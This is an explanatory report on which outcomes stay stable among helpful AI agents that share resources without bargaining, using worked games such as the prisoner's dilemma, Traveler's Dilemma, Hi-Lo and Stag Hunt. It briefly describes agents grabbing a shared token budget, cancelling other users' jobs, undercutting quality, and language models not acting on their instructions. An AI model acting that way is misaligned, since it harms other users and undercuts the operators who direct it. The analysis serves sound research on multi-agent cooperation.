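# Stable outcomes among helpful AI agents that do not bargain

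## What does it mean for an outcome to be stable among agents that want to help?

An outcome is stable, roughly, if nothing inside the group of agents would change it. This report covers which outcomes are stable among AI agents that never make deals and whose developers built them to help one another. AI agents are programs, mostly built on large language models, that act for a user by running code, booking appointments or spending money. Game theory applies to them because it is the mathematical study of situations in which several decision-makers choose actions and each one's result depends on what all of them choose.

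*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes a situation that a research group could easily face. Between four and sixteen researchers each give their own agent a queue of jobs. All the jobs draw on one overnight budget of tokens, the units providers use to measure language model usage, and the budget is too small to run everything. Each agent hears from its own user what is at stake in that user's jobs. It can submit jobs, cancel them, and stop or shrink jobs that are already running, including other people's. Nobody tells the agents to look after the group. Teams of these agents finished far less valuable work than a single agent serving all the researchers.

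If the agents were told to look after each other, whether they would settle on a sensible division of the budget and stay there would depend on what each agent maximises and what the agents may say to one another. It would also depend on what "stay there" means, which is not obvious.

### A game with two agents

In a smaller version of the case, two users, Ada and Ben, have one agent each. An agent can cooperate, by submitting only the jobs that matter, or defect, by submitting everything at once. Each agent chooses without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below come from *Berge Equilibrium in Normal Form Static Games* (Larbani and Zhukovskii, 2017), whose example has two firms that either hold their price or cut it. Ada's number comes first in each cell.

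| | Ben's agent cooperates | Ben's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada's agent cooperates** | 20, 20 | 5, 25 |
| **Ada's agent defects** | 25, 5 | 10, 10 |

This is a complete game because it specifies the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every joint choice. The numbers are *material payoffs*, meaning what an agent, or the user it serves, gets from an outcome before counting any concern for others. Whatever the other agent does, an agent that cooperates lowers its own user's payoff by 5 and raises the other user's by 15.

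An agent's *best response* is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If Ben's agent cooperates, Ada's agent gets 25 by defecting and 20 by cooperating. If Ben's agent defects, the figures are 10 and 5. Defecting is the best response either way, so it strictly dominates cooperating, and the same holds for Ben's agent. Both agents therefore defect, and each user gets 10.

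That joint choice is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a joint choice in which no agent can raise its payoff by changing only its own action. In symbols, a joint choice s* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every other action tᵢ, pᵢ(s*) ≥ pᵢ(tᵢ, s*₋ᵢ), where pᵢ is agent i's payoff and s*₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions in s*. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium, provided the players may randomise.

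An equilibrium need not be good. Mutual defection is *Pareto-dominated*, meaning that another outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. Here, mutual cooperation is better for both agents. Outcomes can also be compared by *total welfare*, the sum of everyone's material payoffs, which is 40 if both cooperate, 30 if one does and 20 if neither does. An outcome can fail to maximize total welfare without being Pareto-dominated. When Ada gets 25 and Ben gets 5, total welfare is lower than under mutual cooperation, but every alternative leaves Ada worse off. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, call the outcome with the highest total welfare the social optimum, though "team optimum" is a more natural name when the agents are helpful.

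A game like this one, in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all do worse if none cooperates than if all do, is a *social dilemma*. This one is a prisoner's dilemma because of the order of its payoffs (25 > 20 > 10 > 5), whether the story is about prisoners, prices or tokens.

### What each agent maximises

So far each agent has maximised its own user's number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry explains that a player's payoffs should already represent everything the player cares about, so it is muddled to say that kinder agents would choose the 20s from the same table. If two prisoners care about each other, their payoffs are different numbers, and they may not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

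Helpfulness therefore belongs in the payoffs. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, borrow a convenient picture of this from the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut. The environment supplies a "given matrix" of material payoffs, each player applies a transformation to it, and the player then acts on the resulting "effective matrix". Call the transformation a *disposition*: the rule that turns material payoffs into what the agent actually tries to maximise. Three dispositions matter most here. A selfish agent maximises its own material payoff. An altruistic agent maximises the other agents' material payoffs and ignores its own. A welfare-maximising agent maximises the sum of everyone's, its own included. If Ada's and Ben's agents share a disposition, the original table turns into one of these games:

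| Ada's agent, Ben's agent | Both selfish | Both altruistic | Both welfare-maximising |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 40, 40 |
| cooperate, defect | 5, 25 | 25, 5 | 30, 30 |
| defect, cooperate | 25, 5 | 5, 25 | 30, 30 |
| defect, defect | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 20, 20 |

The altruistic column is the original with the two numbers in each cell swapped. Haller (2024), in *Berge equilibrium, altruism and social welfare*, calls this the *dual game*. Cooperating now strictly dominates, because it yields 20 rather than 5 if the partner cooperates and 25 rather than 10 if the partner defects. The Nash equilibria of the dual game are the Berge equilibria of the original, which are the outcomes at which neither agent could do more for the other. Welfare-maximising agents play a *common-payoff game*, in which every agent maximises the same function of the joint action. Cooperating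 dominates there too, yielding 40 rather than 30 if the partner cooperates and 30 rather than 20 if the partner defects.

Both kinds of helpful agent thus bring Ada and Ben 20 each. The two kinds act alike because a favour in this game takes 5 from one person and gives 15 to the other. If it took 15 and gave 5, an altruistic agent would still do the favour, but a welfare-maximising agent would not.

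Concern for others also comes in degrees. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) starts from the formula (1 − α) × own payoff + α × total welfare, which runs from selfish at α = 0 to welfare-maximising at α = 1. With two agents, this reduces to one's own payoff plus α times the other's. Cooperating lowers the payoff of Ada's agent by 5 and raises the other agent's by 15, so Ada's agent cooperates once α exceeds one third. Apt and Schäfer instead add α times total welfare to the agent's whole payoff, which makes the threshold for the same game one half. Both thresholds represent the same degree of concern, so thresholds from different papers need converting before they are compared. The altruistic disposition lies on neither scale, since both leave some weight on the agent's own payoff.

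McKee and colleagues train agents with a target ratio between others' reward and their own, and call the extreme case "altruistic". Those agents still collect their own reward, minus a penalty for missing the target, so they are not altruistic in the strict sense used here.

An assistant that would do anything for Ada but gives no weight to Ben is selfish in this vocabulary, even if it sounds selfless. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of two saints, one devoted to the hungry children of Calcutta and the other to those of Bogotá, whom an aid agency's donation rules place in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither saint cares about herself, but they also lack concern for each other's cause. An agent that its developer has trained to be "helpful" may lack that concern too.

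According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists standardly use a payoff function to describe whatever an agent's choices consistently tend to bring about. Saying that an agent "wants" an outcome in this sense implies nothing about an inner life, so the theory can cover a bee or a firm. It does not apply to a system whose choices fit no such function.

### What "without bargaining" rules out

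*Bargaining* means exchanging offers, threats or conditional promises to reach an agreement before acting. Without it, Ada's agent cannot threaten to kill Ben's jobs or propose to hold back its own minor jobs if Ben's agent does the same. The agents also cannot make binding contracts or side payments.

Agents that do not bargain still have several ways to coordinate. They may share habits because they come from the same training, and an operator may give them all the same instructions. They can also watch what the others did last time and state plain facts, such as how many tokens a job needs.

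Nash's own condition was stricter, since he assumed that each participant acts without collaboration or communication. He contrasted this with cooperative games, in which players may communicate and form coalitions that an umpire enforces. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* article also distinguishes the two by enforcement. Cooperative game theory allows players to make binding agreements before play, while non-cooperative theory deals with choices that nobody can enforce. The labels are misleading, because two altruistic agents helping each other without a contract are playing a non-cooperative game. Machine learning researchers use "cooperative" in yet another way. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines a cooperative setting as one in which all agents receive a common reward.

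Selfish agents could agree to cooperate and get 20 each if an umpire enforced the agreement. Without enforcement, a promise to cooperate is what game theorists call cheap talk. Even if Ada's selfish agent believes the other agent's promise, it gets 25 by defecting and only 20 by cooperating. Altruistic and welfare-maximising agents would cooperate without any promise. Unenforced promises therefore don't change the outcome of this game, whichever disposition the two agents share. They can matter in games with several equilibria, where the agents must coordinate on one.

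The line between bargaining and not bargaining is not always clear. Nash pointed out that one can model a negotiation as a series of moves in a larger non-cooperative game, so "without bargaining" describes which moves the agents have. Paliskara and colleagues ran some teams whose agents had no way to communicate, and those teams clearly fit the description. Agents in their other teams could send messages, so they could also make offers.

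Clearer information can change what agents choose, even when they don't communicate. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of sixteen language-model agents one job to run on either of two servers. The agents exchanged no messages and read the same out-of-date report, which still listed one server as down after it had recovered. When the instructions mentioned that this server might recover, a more explicit layout of the same figures raised the share of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that tried the server from 1.4% to 99.3%.

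### Three things "stable" can mean

*No agent wants to change its action.* A Nash equilibrium is stable in this sense, and what an agent wants depends on its disposition. In the last round of one of Ezaki and colleagues' tests, nine agents still have jobs to run, and the larger server can take six jobs and the smaller one two. If all nine choose the larger server, each succeeds with probability 6/9. This is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could switch and succeed for certain. A split of seven on the larger server and two on the smaller is an equilibrium, even for agents that care only about their own jobs. An agent that moved from the larger server to the smaller would cut its chance from 6/7 to 2/3, and the two on the smaller server are already sure to succeed.

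A split of six and three also completes eight jobs, the most possible. This split is not stable if each agent cares only about its own job, because the three agents sharing the smaller server each succeed with probability 2/3, and any one of them could raise that to 6/7 by moving to the larger one. If every agent instead maximises the number of jobs the group completes, the set of stable outcomes grows to include six and three, because no move can raise the total above eight.

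Another test is whether several agents would gain by changing their actions together. Mutual defection between selfish agents passes the one-agent test but fails this one, because both gain if both switch. It is debatable how much that failure matters among agents that cannot make agreements, since something else would have to prompt them to switch together. Common training or a new shared instruction might do that.

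*A learning process settles on the outcome.* An equilibrium can exist without agents ever reaching it. In 24 of their Haiku runs, Ezaki and colleagues described the possible recovery and shared a record of one successful request. In every one of these runs, the nine remaining agents all chose the larger server and left the other idle. This behaviour was consistent, but it was not an equilibrium. Whether agents would leave such a pattern depends on whether, and how, they learn from results. People have to learn even the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that laboratory subjects tend to cooperate at first and defect after some rounds. For artificial learners, Du and colleagues stress that every improvement in one agent's behaviour changes the environment in which the others are learning.

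Learning can also leave an equilibrium after reaching it. Nash's paper contains an example in which both players get 1 if each picks its first action and 0 otherwise. If both pick their second action, neither can gain by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. But neither loses by switching either, and once one player switches to its first action, the other gains by doing the same. Nash labelled this equilibrium an example of instability.

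*The disposition itself persists.* Ada and Ben can presumably reconfigure their assistants. Suppose each chooses an altruistic or a selfish assistant without seeing the other's choice, and judges the result by material payoff. Two altruistic assistants earn their users 20 each, and two selfish ones earn them 10 each. If one assistant is altruistic and the other selfish, the altruistic one's user gets 5 and the other user gets 25. These payoffs are the same as in the original table, so the choice of disposition is also a prisoner's dilemma. Neither altruistic agent wants to change its action, but each user would gain by replacing their agent with a selfish one. The payoffs stay the same if welfare-maximising assistants take the place of the altruistic ones. The situation would change if a developer that cares about both users trained one model for both, because it would have no reason to make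 the swap.

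## When do helpful agents' payoffs actually align?

A developer that cares about both Ada and Ben could train their agents to maximise the two users' total. The agents would then have the same payoff at every joint choice, which is the strictest sense of "aligned payoffs". Looser kinds of alignment are easier to achieve but guarantee less, and one of them still allows the worst outcome in the table.

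### From identical payoffs to a shared potential

When agents have identical payoffs, an outcome that is best for one is best for all, so no agent can gain by changing its own choice. Any such outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The same is true if the payoffs differ but every agent ranks the outcomes in the same order.

Two agents can rank outcomes the same way and still disagree about risk. Suppose Ada's agent values a full run of the night's jobs at 10, a partial run at 9 and a crash at 0, while Ben's agent values them at 10, 1 and 0. Given a choice between a certain partial run and a coin flip between a full run and a crash, Ada's agent would choose the partial run (9 against an expected 5), while Ben's agent would choose the coin flip (an expected 5 against 1). Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, therefore count two players' preferences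 as identical only if they also agree about gambles. This happens exactly when one payoff function is a positive affine transformation of the other, meaning that you can turn one into the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

A *potential game* asks for much less. In such a game a single function of the joint choice, the potential, tracks every agent's gain from changing its own action. Formally, P is an exact potential if, for every agent i, any two of its actions sᵢ and tᵢ, and any choice s₋ᵢ by the others,

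pᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − pᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) = P(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − P(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

An ordinal potential only has to rise, by any amount, whenever the agent's payoff rises. Yildiz (2024) explains in *Potential Games* that agents in a potential game have the same incentives to deviate as they would if they had a common payoff, even though they may be in considerable conflict. Yildiz's examples include the prisoner's dilemma.

In Ada and Ben's game, defecting raises an agent's own payoff by 5 whether the other agent cooperates (25 − 20) or defects (10 − 5). The game's potential, P, must rise by the same amount for each agent that defects, so if P is 0 at mutual cooperation, it is 5 when one agent defects and 10 when both do.

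| | Potential | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0 | 40 |
| One defects | 5 | 30 |
| Both defect | 10 | 20 |

The potential P is highest at mutual defection, where total welfare is lowest. In every row, P equals (40 − total welfare)/2, so two selfish agents in this game have the same incentives as a team trying to minimize the users' total welfare.

This can happen because a potential reflects only what each agent can change by itself. Ada gets 5 if her own agent defects, plus either 20 or 5 depending on whether Ben's agent cooperates. Her agent can't control the second part, so that part doesn't affect what a selfish agent does. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) introduced a way to split any finite game into a potential part, a "harmonic" part and a nonstrategic part. *Decomposition of games* (2019) defines the nonstrategic part as one in which each player's payoff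 depends only on what the other players do. The nonstrategic part never affects which outcomes are equilibria, but it has a large effect on how good they are.

Suppose instead that Ben's agent gave Ada 20 by defecting and 5 by cooperating, and that Ada's agent did the same for Ben. Each agent would still gain 5 by defecting, so the potential would be the same and mutual defection would still be the only equilibrium. But mutual defection would now give each user 25, while mutual cooperation would give each user 5. So we can't tell from a shared potential alone whether the agents will reach a good outcome.

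A potential still guarantees that a finite game has an equilibrium without randomising, because no agent can gain by changing only its own action at the outcome where the potential is highest. Apt and Schäfer also prove that in any finite game with an ordinal potential, some finite amount of concern for total welfare makes a team optimum an equilibrium. These games include finite congestion games, where agents slow one another down by using the same resource.

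### Which dispositions produce a common payoff

Welfare-maximising agents all maximise the same sum, so they play a common-payoff game if they have the same beliefs. If their beliefs differ, they may not. Suppose the remaining budget covers one more job. Ada's job is worth 30 if its data are clean and nothing otherwise, and Ben's is worth 15 for certain. Ada's agent thinks the data are 80% likely to be clean, so it expects 24 from Ada's job and would run it. Ben's agent puts the chance at 30%, so it expects 9 from Ada's job and would run Ben's. Neither agent favours its own user, but their different beliefs lead them to maximise different expected totals.

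Having different evidence is less of a problem. If the agents share a *prior*, the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence, then they agree on the expected total for every pair of rules for responding to evidence. Choosing the rules is therefore a common-payoff game, even though each agent will later know things the other does not.

Altruistic agents don't play a common-payoff game, because Ada's agent maximises Ben's payoff and Ben's agent maximises Ada's. If only Ada's agent cooperates, its payoff is 25 and Ben's agent's is 5. Selfish agents would have these payoffs reversed, so altruistic agents disagree about the outcome just as much. In this game, each altruistic agent cooperates because that gives the other user 15 more, however much its own user loses. But altruism doesn't remove conflicts between users. If one overnight slot is left and it is worth 10 to whoever gets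 it, each altruistic agent has a higher payoff when the other user gets it.

The same is true of larger groups. If W is total welfare and pᵢ is the material payoff of agent i's user, altruistic agent i maximises W − pᵢ and altruistic agent j maximises W − pⱼ. These objectives differ by the gap between the two users' material payoffs, so they are equivalent only if that gap is constant. In that case, selfish agents would also share an objective.

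Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine (2017), in *Empathy in Bimatrix Games*, call pure altruism logically inconsistent unless some selfishness balances it. A difficulty certainly arises if Ada's agent and Ben's agent each care about the other's overall satisfaction rather than about a material payoff. Each is then exactly as satisfied as the other, and nothing determines how satisfied they are. Defining altruism over material payoffs avoids this problem.

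### How much concern is enough

Agents can cooperate without a common payoff. Suppose each agent maximises its own user's payoff plus λ times the other user's. As before, cooperating is dominant in Ada and Ben's game once λ exceeds 1/3.

The agents' payoffs are still far apart at that point. At λ = 0.4, they are 27 and 15 if Ada's agent defects alone. Powers and colleagues' formulas imply that this mutual concern multiplies any gap between the agents' payoffs by 1 − λ, which here reduces it from 20 to 12. The agents would still disagree about who should get the better deal, but both would cooperate.

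Powers and colleagues derive a threshold for every symmetric prisoner's dilemma. Let R be the payoff from mutual cooperation, T a lone defector's payoff, S a lone cooperator's and P the payoff from mutual defection. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if both agents' λ exceeds (T − R)/(R − S), which is 5/15 here. For cooperation to be dominant, an agent must prefer to cooperate even with a defector, so λ must also exceed (P − S)/(T − P). That is also 5/15 here, but only because the favour lowers the giver's payoff by 5 and raises the other agent's by 15 whatever the other agent does.

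The two thresholds can easily differ. If mutual defection paid 12 instead of 10, the threshold for helping a defector would rise to 7/13, or about 0.54. Agents with λ = 0.45 would then have two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If mutual defection paid 7, that threshold would fall to 2/18, or about 0.11, and each agent with λ = 0.2 would want to cooperate only if the other defected. Moderate concern for others can thus turn a social dilemma into a coordination problem instead of solving it.

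Apt and Schäfer's *selfishness level* is the lowest α, on their scale of concern for total welfare, at which some team optimum becomes a Nash equilibrium (strictly, the limit of such values). The *appeal factor* of a profitable deviation from the optimum is the agent's gain divided by the loss in total welfare. In a game with one team optimum, the selfishness level is the largest appeal factor. When Ada's agent defects from mutual cooperation, it gains 5 and total welfare falls from 40 to 30, so the selfishness level is 5/10 = 1/2. Total welfare already includes the agent's own payoff, so α converts to the other scale as λ = α/(1 + α), which again gives 1/3.

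The measure is most informative about larger groups. If cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and gives b to each of the other n − 1 agents' users, the selfishness level is c/(b(n − 1) − c). With c = 5 and b = 15, that is 1/2 for two agents, 1/8 for four and 1/44 for sixteen. Agents in larger groups need less concern for others to cooperate because each favour helps more people.

The opposite is true when the group splits a fixed benefit. In a public goods game, n agents contribute to a pot, an outside authority multiplies the pot by a factor m, and everyone gets an equal share. The selfishness level is (1 − m/n)/(m − 1) when n is at least m. With m = 1.5, it rises from 0.5 for two agents to about 1.8 for sixteen. A shared overnight token budget is probably more like the pot than the favour, because the tokens one agent gives up can only be spent once.

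For some games the selfishness level is infinite. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, each agent takes a fraction sᵢ of a resource and gets sᵢ(1 − t), where t is the total that all agents take, or nothing if t exceeds 1. Total welfare is t(1 − t), which is highest at t = 1/2. Suppose two agents take 0.25 each. If one raises its take to 0.26, it gains 0.0024 while total welfare falls by only 0.0001, so the appeal factor is 24. The appeal factor grows without limit as the increase shrinks, so no finite α keeps the agents exactly at the optimum.

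When the selfishness level is infinite, partly selfish agents will miss the optimum, but they may miss it by very little. Two selfish agents in that game would take two thirds of the resource between them and reach 89% of the maximum welfare. With α = 1, they would take 57% and reach 98%.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) set a stricter test in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, requiring a team optimum to be a dominant strategy. They ask what share of its own reward each agent can keep if it gives the rest to the others. With two agents, keeping a share s is equivalent to λ = (1 − s)/s, so Ada's and Ben's agents could each keep up to three quarters. The paper's agents transfer reward under a binding contract, but a developer can create the same incentives without one by building the same weights into its agents.

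These thresholds all come from games small enough to solve on paper. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates such thresholds for learning agents in Melting Pot, a suite of simulated multi-agent environments. In Commons Harvest, agents pick apples that regrow more slowly as a patch empties and never regrow once it is bare. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. The agents first learned to play for their own reward alone. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four kept the patches alive, but groups of five to seven stripped them.

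The researchers then increased the share of reward that agents gave away until the group's total stopped improving. In Commons Harvest, the average total jumped from 295 to 540 when the share each agent kept fell from 33% to 29%. In Clean Up, the total was highest when agents kept 25%, and one agent became a full-time cleaner whose only income was its share of the others' apples. The agents kept such small shares partly because each had six others to share with. An agent that keeps 29% weights each of the others' rewards about 0.4 times as much as its own, and one that keeps 25% weights them half as much. A fully welfare-maximising agent would keep one seventh.

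These figures are rough because they come from five training runs at each of nine sharing ratios, and they describe agents that had already learned selfish habits. Agents that had previously trained only by themselves learned to cooperate with slightly less sharing, though more slowly. In those runs, agents did best in both environments at the estimated threshold, not with a full team reward. The researchers suggest that a larger personal stake helps an agent learn which of its actions earned reward. If so, perfectly aligned payoffs are not always the best for training.

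### Near-perfect alignment with the worst result

Agents whose payoffs are almost identical can still produce much worse outcomes than agents whose payoffs are identical. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example based on the Traveler's Dilemma. Two AI agents each provide one part of a service and choose its quality, from 0 to 7. The service's overall quality, q, is the lower of the two numbers, and humanity cares only about q. Each agent also cares about q, but it gets a bonus of 4 if its own quality is the lower one, or 2 if the two are equal.

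If both agents choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. If one drops to 6, it gets 6 + 4 = 10. Undercutting by one always lowers the quality term by 1 and raises the bonus by 2, so an agent gains by undercutting at every level above zero. At 0 and 0 each agent gets 2, and one that raised its quality alone would get 0. Both choosing 0 is the game's only equilibrium, and it gives the worst possible service.

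Allowing more quality levels makes the agents' interests look even closer. With levels from 0 to 100 and the same bonus, their payoffs never differ by more than 4, yet the only equilibrium is still zero. Sourbut and colleagues measure this closeness with *collective alignment*, which rescales each agent's payoffs to a standard size, finds the average distance between those payoffs and the group's rescaled total, and subtracts it from 1. In the version used in their experiments, the Traveler's Dilemma with 101 levels scores about 0.92. Ada's and Ben's agents with λ = 0.4 score only about 0.35, even though cooperation is dominant for them. Sourbut and colleagues prove that as the number of levels grows, collective alignment approaches 1 while the only equilibrium loses nearly all the welfare the agents could have gained.

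Whether an agent undercuts therefore depends on how it compares two neighbouring outcomes, not on how similar the agents' payoffs are across all outcomes. A small bonus can decide that comparison even when the agents share large stakes. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's game, undercutting from 7 and 7 gains an agent 1 and costs the other 3. If each agent put a weight of more than 1/3 on the other's payoff, top quality would become an equilibrium. But so would every other matching pair of qualities, and 0 and 0 would remain one, because an agent that raised its own quality alone would lose 2 and give the other only 2.

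The equilibrium may also predict behavior poorly. Apt and Schäfer cite experiments in which human subjects tend to cooperate in the Traveler's Dilemma despite the theory. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect software to behave differently, because typical learning algorithms that consider only the learner's own payoff would converge to zero.

### Where alignment comes from in deployed systems

In Conitzer and Oesterheld's second interpretation of their game, each agent is perfectly aligned with a different part of humanity, and the two parts have slightly conflicting aims. AI assistants that work for different people are in a similar position.

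Agents from the same developer can still have different payoffs. A company may train one model to help "the user" and run one copy for Ada and another for Ben. The copies are the same program, but one's user is Ada and the other's is Ben, so their payoffs differ. To give them a common payoff, the company has to reward the copies in training for what happens to both users.

An operator can also try to give all the agents the same payoff through an instruction, such as "maximise the total value of the jobs the group completes". The instruction "do your best for your researcher" would instead give each agent a different payoff. Even a well-chosen instruction does not guarantee that the agents will have the intended payoff, because language models do not always act on their instructions.

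Like the two saints, users with different aims can be in a social dilemma without being selfish. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds with $10,000 each to give away. Both count a dollar spent against global warming as 2 units of good, and each counts a dollar spent cleaning the streets of its own town as 3. If both give to the climate, each counts 40,000 units of good. If both clean streets, each counts 30,000. If one cleans streets while the other gives to the climate, the first counts 50,000 and the second 20,000. The funds are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, even though they agree about a major cause. Giving to the climate instead of cleaning streets lowers a fund's own total by 10,000 and raises the other's by 20,000, so a fund would prefer it only if it put more than half as much weight on the other's values as on its own.

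Sourbut and colleagues call situations like these *delegation games*. Each human, or principal, hands all decisions to one agent, and the agents then play a game. Its outcome gives one set of payoffs to the agents and another to the principals. *Individual alignment* is how closely an agent's preferences match its own principal's. *Collective alignment* is how closely the players' preferences match one another, measured either among the agents or among the principals.

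Two self-driving cars illustrate the difference. Each can take the motorway, worth 6 to it, or a coastal road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If one took the coast instead, it would get 2 and the other 6, raising the total from 6 to 8. Both cars are perfectly aligned individually, because each does what its passenger wants, and the lower total results from how their choices interact. A car that took the coast against its passenger's wishes would be individually misaligned.

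Aligning each agent more closely with its own principal cannot fix that problem. Sourbut and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma to prove that even if every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and always plays a best response, the only equilibrium can lose almost all of the welfare at stake. An assistant could therefore pass every test of whether it does what its own user wants, and its developer could still learn little about how a group of such assistants will behave.

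Their analysis also includes capabilities. An agent's individual capability is how close it comes to a best response. The group's collective capability is how much better it does than its worst equilibrium, however it manages this. The principals' loss is then at most the sum of terms for individual misalignment, poor individual play and poor cooperation, plus a remainder that depends on how the agents' payoffs are scaled.

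The scaling of payoffs matters even when each agent is perfectly aligned with its user. Suppose Ben's agent records his payoffs on a scale ten times as large as Ada's. It is still perfectly aligned with Ben, since multiplying by ten changes none of his preferences. But if both agents maximise the sum of the recorded numbers, mutual cooperation scores 20 + 200 = 220, while Ada's agent cooperating alone scores 5 + 250 = 255. The agents would agree on the second outcome, and the users would get 5 and 25. No other outcome is better for both users, but their total is 30 instead of 40. Sourbut and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect alignment between each agent and its principal and perfect capabilities, the outcome is sure to be Pareto-optimal for the principals, but it is sure to maximise their total only if the agents' payoffs keep the same proportions as the principals'. Somebody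 therefore has to choose how welfare-maximising agents weigh one user's gains against another's.

In simulations with small random games, the principals' welfare rose with all four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability. That ranking may not hold in larger systems, since coordination is fairly easy in a game with about ten outcomes. The model also assumes one agent per principal, so it does not directly cover a single assistant that serves a whole team.

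### Two developers with one welfare function

Suppose two companies do settle the exchange rate, agreeing on exactly which welfare function their agents should maximise, and each builds its own agent. The agents can still fail each other badly, for two reasons.

One problem is *equilibrium selection*. Several combinations of agents may maximise the same welfare function, and each company may build its agent for a different combination. For example, suppose Ada's and Ben's agents both need the same compute slot every night. A job that has the slot to itself is worth 10, but if both agents claim the slot, both jobs fail. Taking turns is fair and wastes nothing, but there are two ways to do it. One company builds Ada's agent to claim the even nights, expecting the other agent to claim the odd ones. The other company does the same with Ben's agent. The agents then collide on every even night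 and leave the slot empty on every odd one. Each company could have missed this in testing if it only paired its agent with copies that claimed the odd nights.

The other reason is *prior selection*. Standard game theory usually assumes that players with private information share a prior about it, but separately trained agents may not share one. Suppose a joint job runs only if both agents send their part to the same server. The old server works 60% of the time. Ada's agent estimates that the new one works 90% of the time, and Ben's agent estimates 20%. If each assumes the other shares its estimate, Ada's agent picks the new server, Ben's agent picks the old one, and the job never runs, which is worse than if both had used either server. Each estimate might have been reasonable given what that agent saw in training, so it may not be possible to say that either company made a mistake.

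A sceptic could reply that companies able to agree on a welfare function could also agree on schedules and priors, or deploy one agent between them. On this view, the real difficulty is that an agent doesn't know enough about its partner. That seems right, but the difficulty remains. There are reasons to want several developers, such as avoiding a single point of failure or a concentration of power. Companies may also agree on a general principle but not on what their agents will do in every situation they could meet. And if a company accepted the welfare function only as a compromise, the others may want their agents to punish departures from it, which reintroduces the conditional threats that agents without bargaining do not make.

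### When the assumption holds

It is safe to treat a group of helpful agents as having one common payoff if:

- every agent maximises the same total, which includes the users it does not work for;
- the agents use the same exchange rate between one user's gains and another's;
- they have the same beliefs, or at least the same prior;
- what they do, and not only what their instructions say, fits that total.

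If the agents come from different developers, the developers also need to give them the same convention for choosing among equally good joint plans, because a common payoff does not determine which plan to choose.

A weaker condition is enough to keep a particular good outcome stable. Whenever an agent could benefit its own user by leaving that outcome, its weight λ on the other users must be at least its own user's gain divided by the others' combined loss. This must hold for every agent and every action open to it.

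## If the agents share one payoff, are the stable outcomes good ones?

If Ada's and Ben's agents meet every condition for a common payoff, their best joint choice is a Nash equilibrium, since no switch can raise a payoff that is already at its highest.

Even when agents have identical payoffs, a stable outcome can be worse for all of them than another outcome. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its action alone, but reaching the better outcome may require two agents to change together.

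### Hi-Lo and the Stag Hunt

Suppose a joint job runs only if both agents send their halves to the same server. The result is worth 9 to each user if the agents choose the fast server, H, and 7 if they choose the slow one, L. Game theorists call this Hi-Lo.

| | Ben's agent chooses H | Ben's agent chooses L |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada's agent chooses H** | 9, 9 | 0, 0 |
| **Ada's agent chooses L** | 0, 0 | 7, 7 |

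The team does best when both agents choose H. Both choosing L is also an equilibrium, because an agent that moved to the fast server alone would cut the payoff from 7 to 0. In a third equilibrium, worse than either, each agent picks H with probability 7/16 and each user can expect only about 3.9.

A better fast server would not remove the bad equilibrium. Even if the payoff for H were 900, both agents choosing L would still be stable, although only just. In the original game, Ada's agent does better with H if it thinks the chance that Ben's agent will choose H is above 7/16. In the new game, that threshold falls to 7/907, which is less than 1%.

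*Mutual support in games* (Colman, Körner and colleagues, 2011) uses payoffs of 2 and 1 in place of 9 and 7, and explains why more careful reasoning does not help. Ada's agent has a reason to choose H only if it expects Ben's agent to choose H. Ben's agent has the same problem, so its choice depends on what it expects of Ada's agent, and the regress never ends.

More concern for others doesn't help either. Welfare-maximising agents would have payoffs of 18, 14 and 0, which are double the original payoffs and leave the agents with the same problem. Altruistic agents would each adopt the other's payoff as their own, which changes nothing because the two payoffs are already equal. The agents would still lack a shared expectation about which server to use.

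The Stag Hunt is a harder test of good will because selfish agents don't start with identical payoffs. Each agent can contribute to a joint run (C) or work on its own user's job (D). The joint run is worth 9 to each user, but an agent that contributes alone gets nothing for its user. A private job is worth 8 if the other agent is not competing for the machine and 7 if it is. The numbers come from Colman and colleagues.

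| Ada's agent, Ben's agent | Both selfish | Both welfare-maximising |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | 9, 9 | 18, 18 |
| C, D | 0, 8 | 8, 8 |
| D, C | 8, 0 | 8, 8 |
| D, D | 7, 7 | 14, 14 |

Selfish agents have two equilibria, (C, C) and (D, D). Welfare-maximising agents have the same two, because if one agent alone switched from D to C at (D, D), the total payoff would fall from 14 to 8. Colman and colleagues conclude that the game is strategically unchanged.

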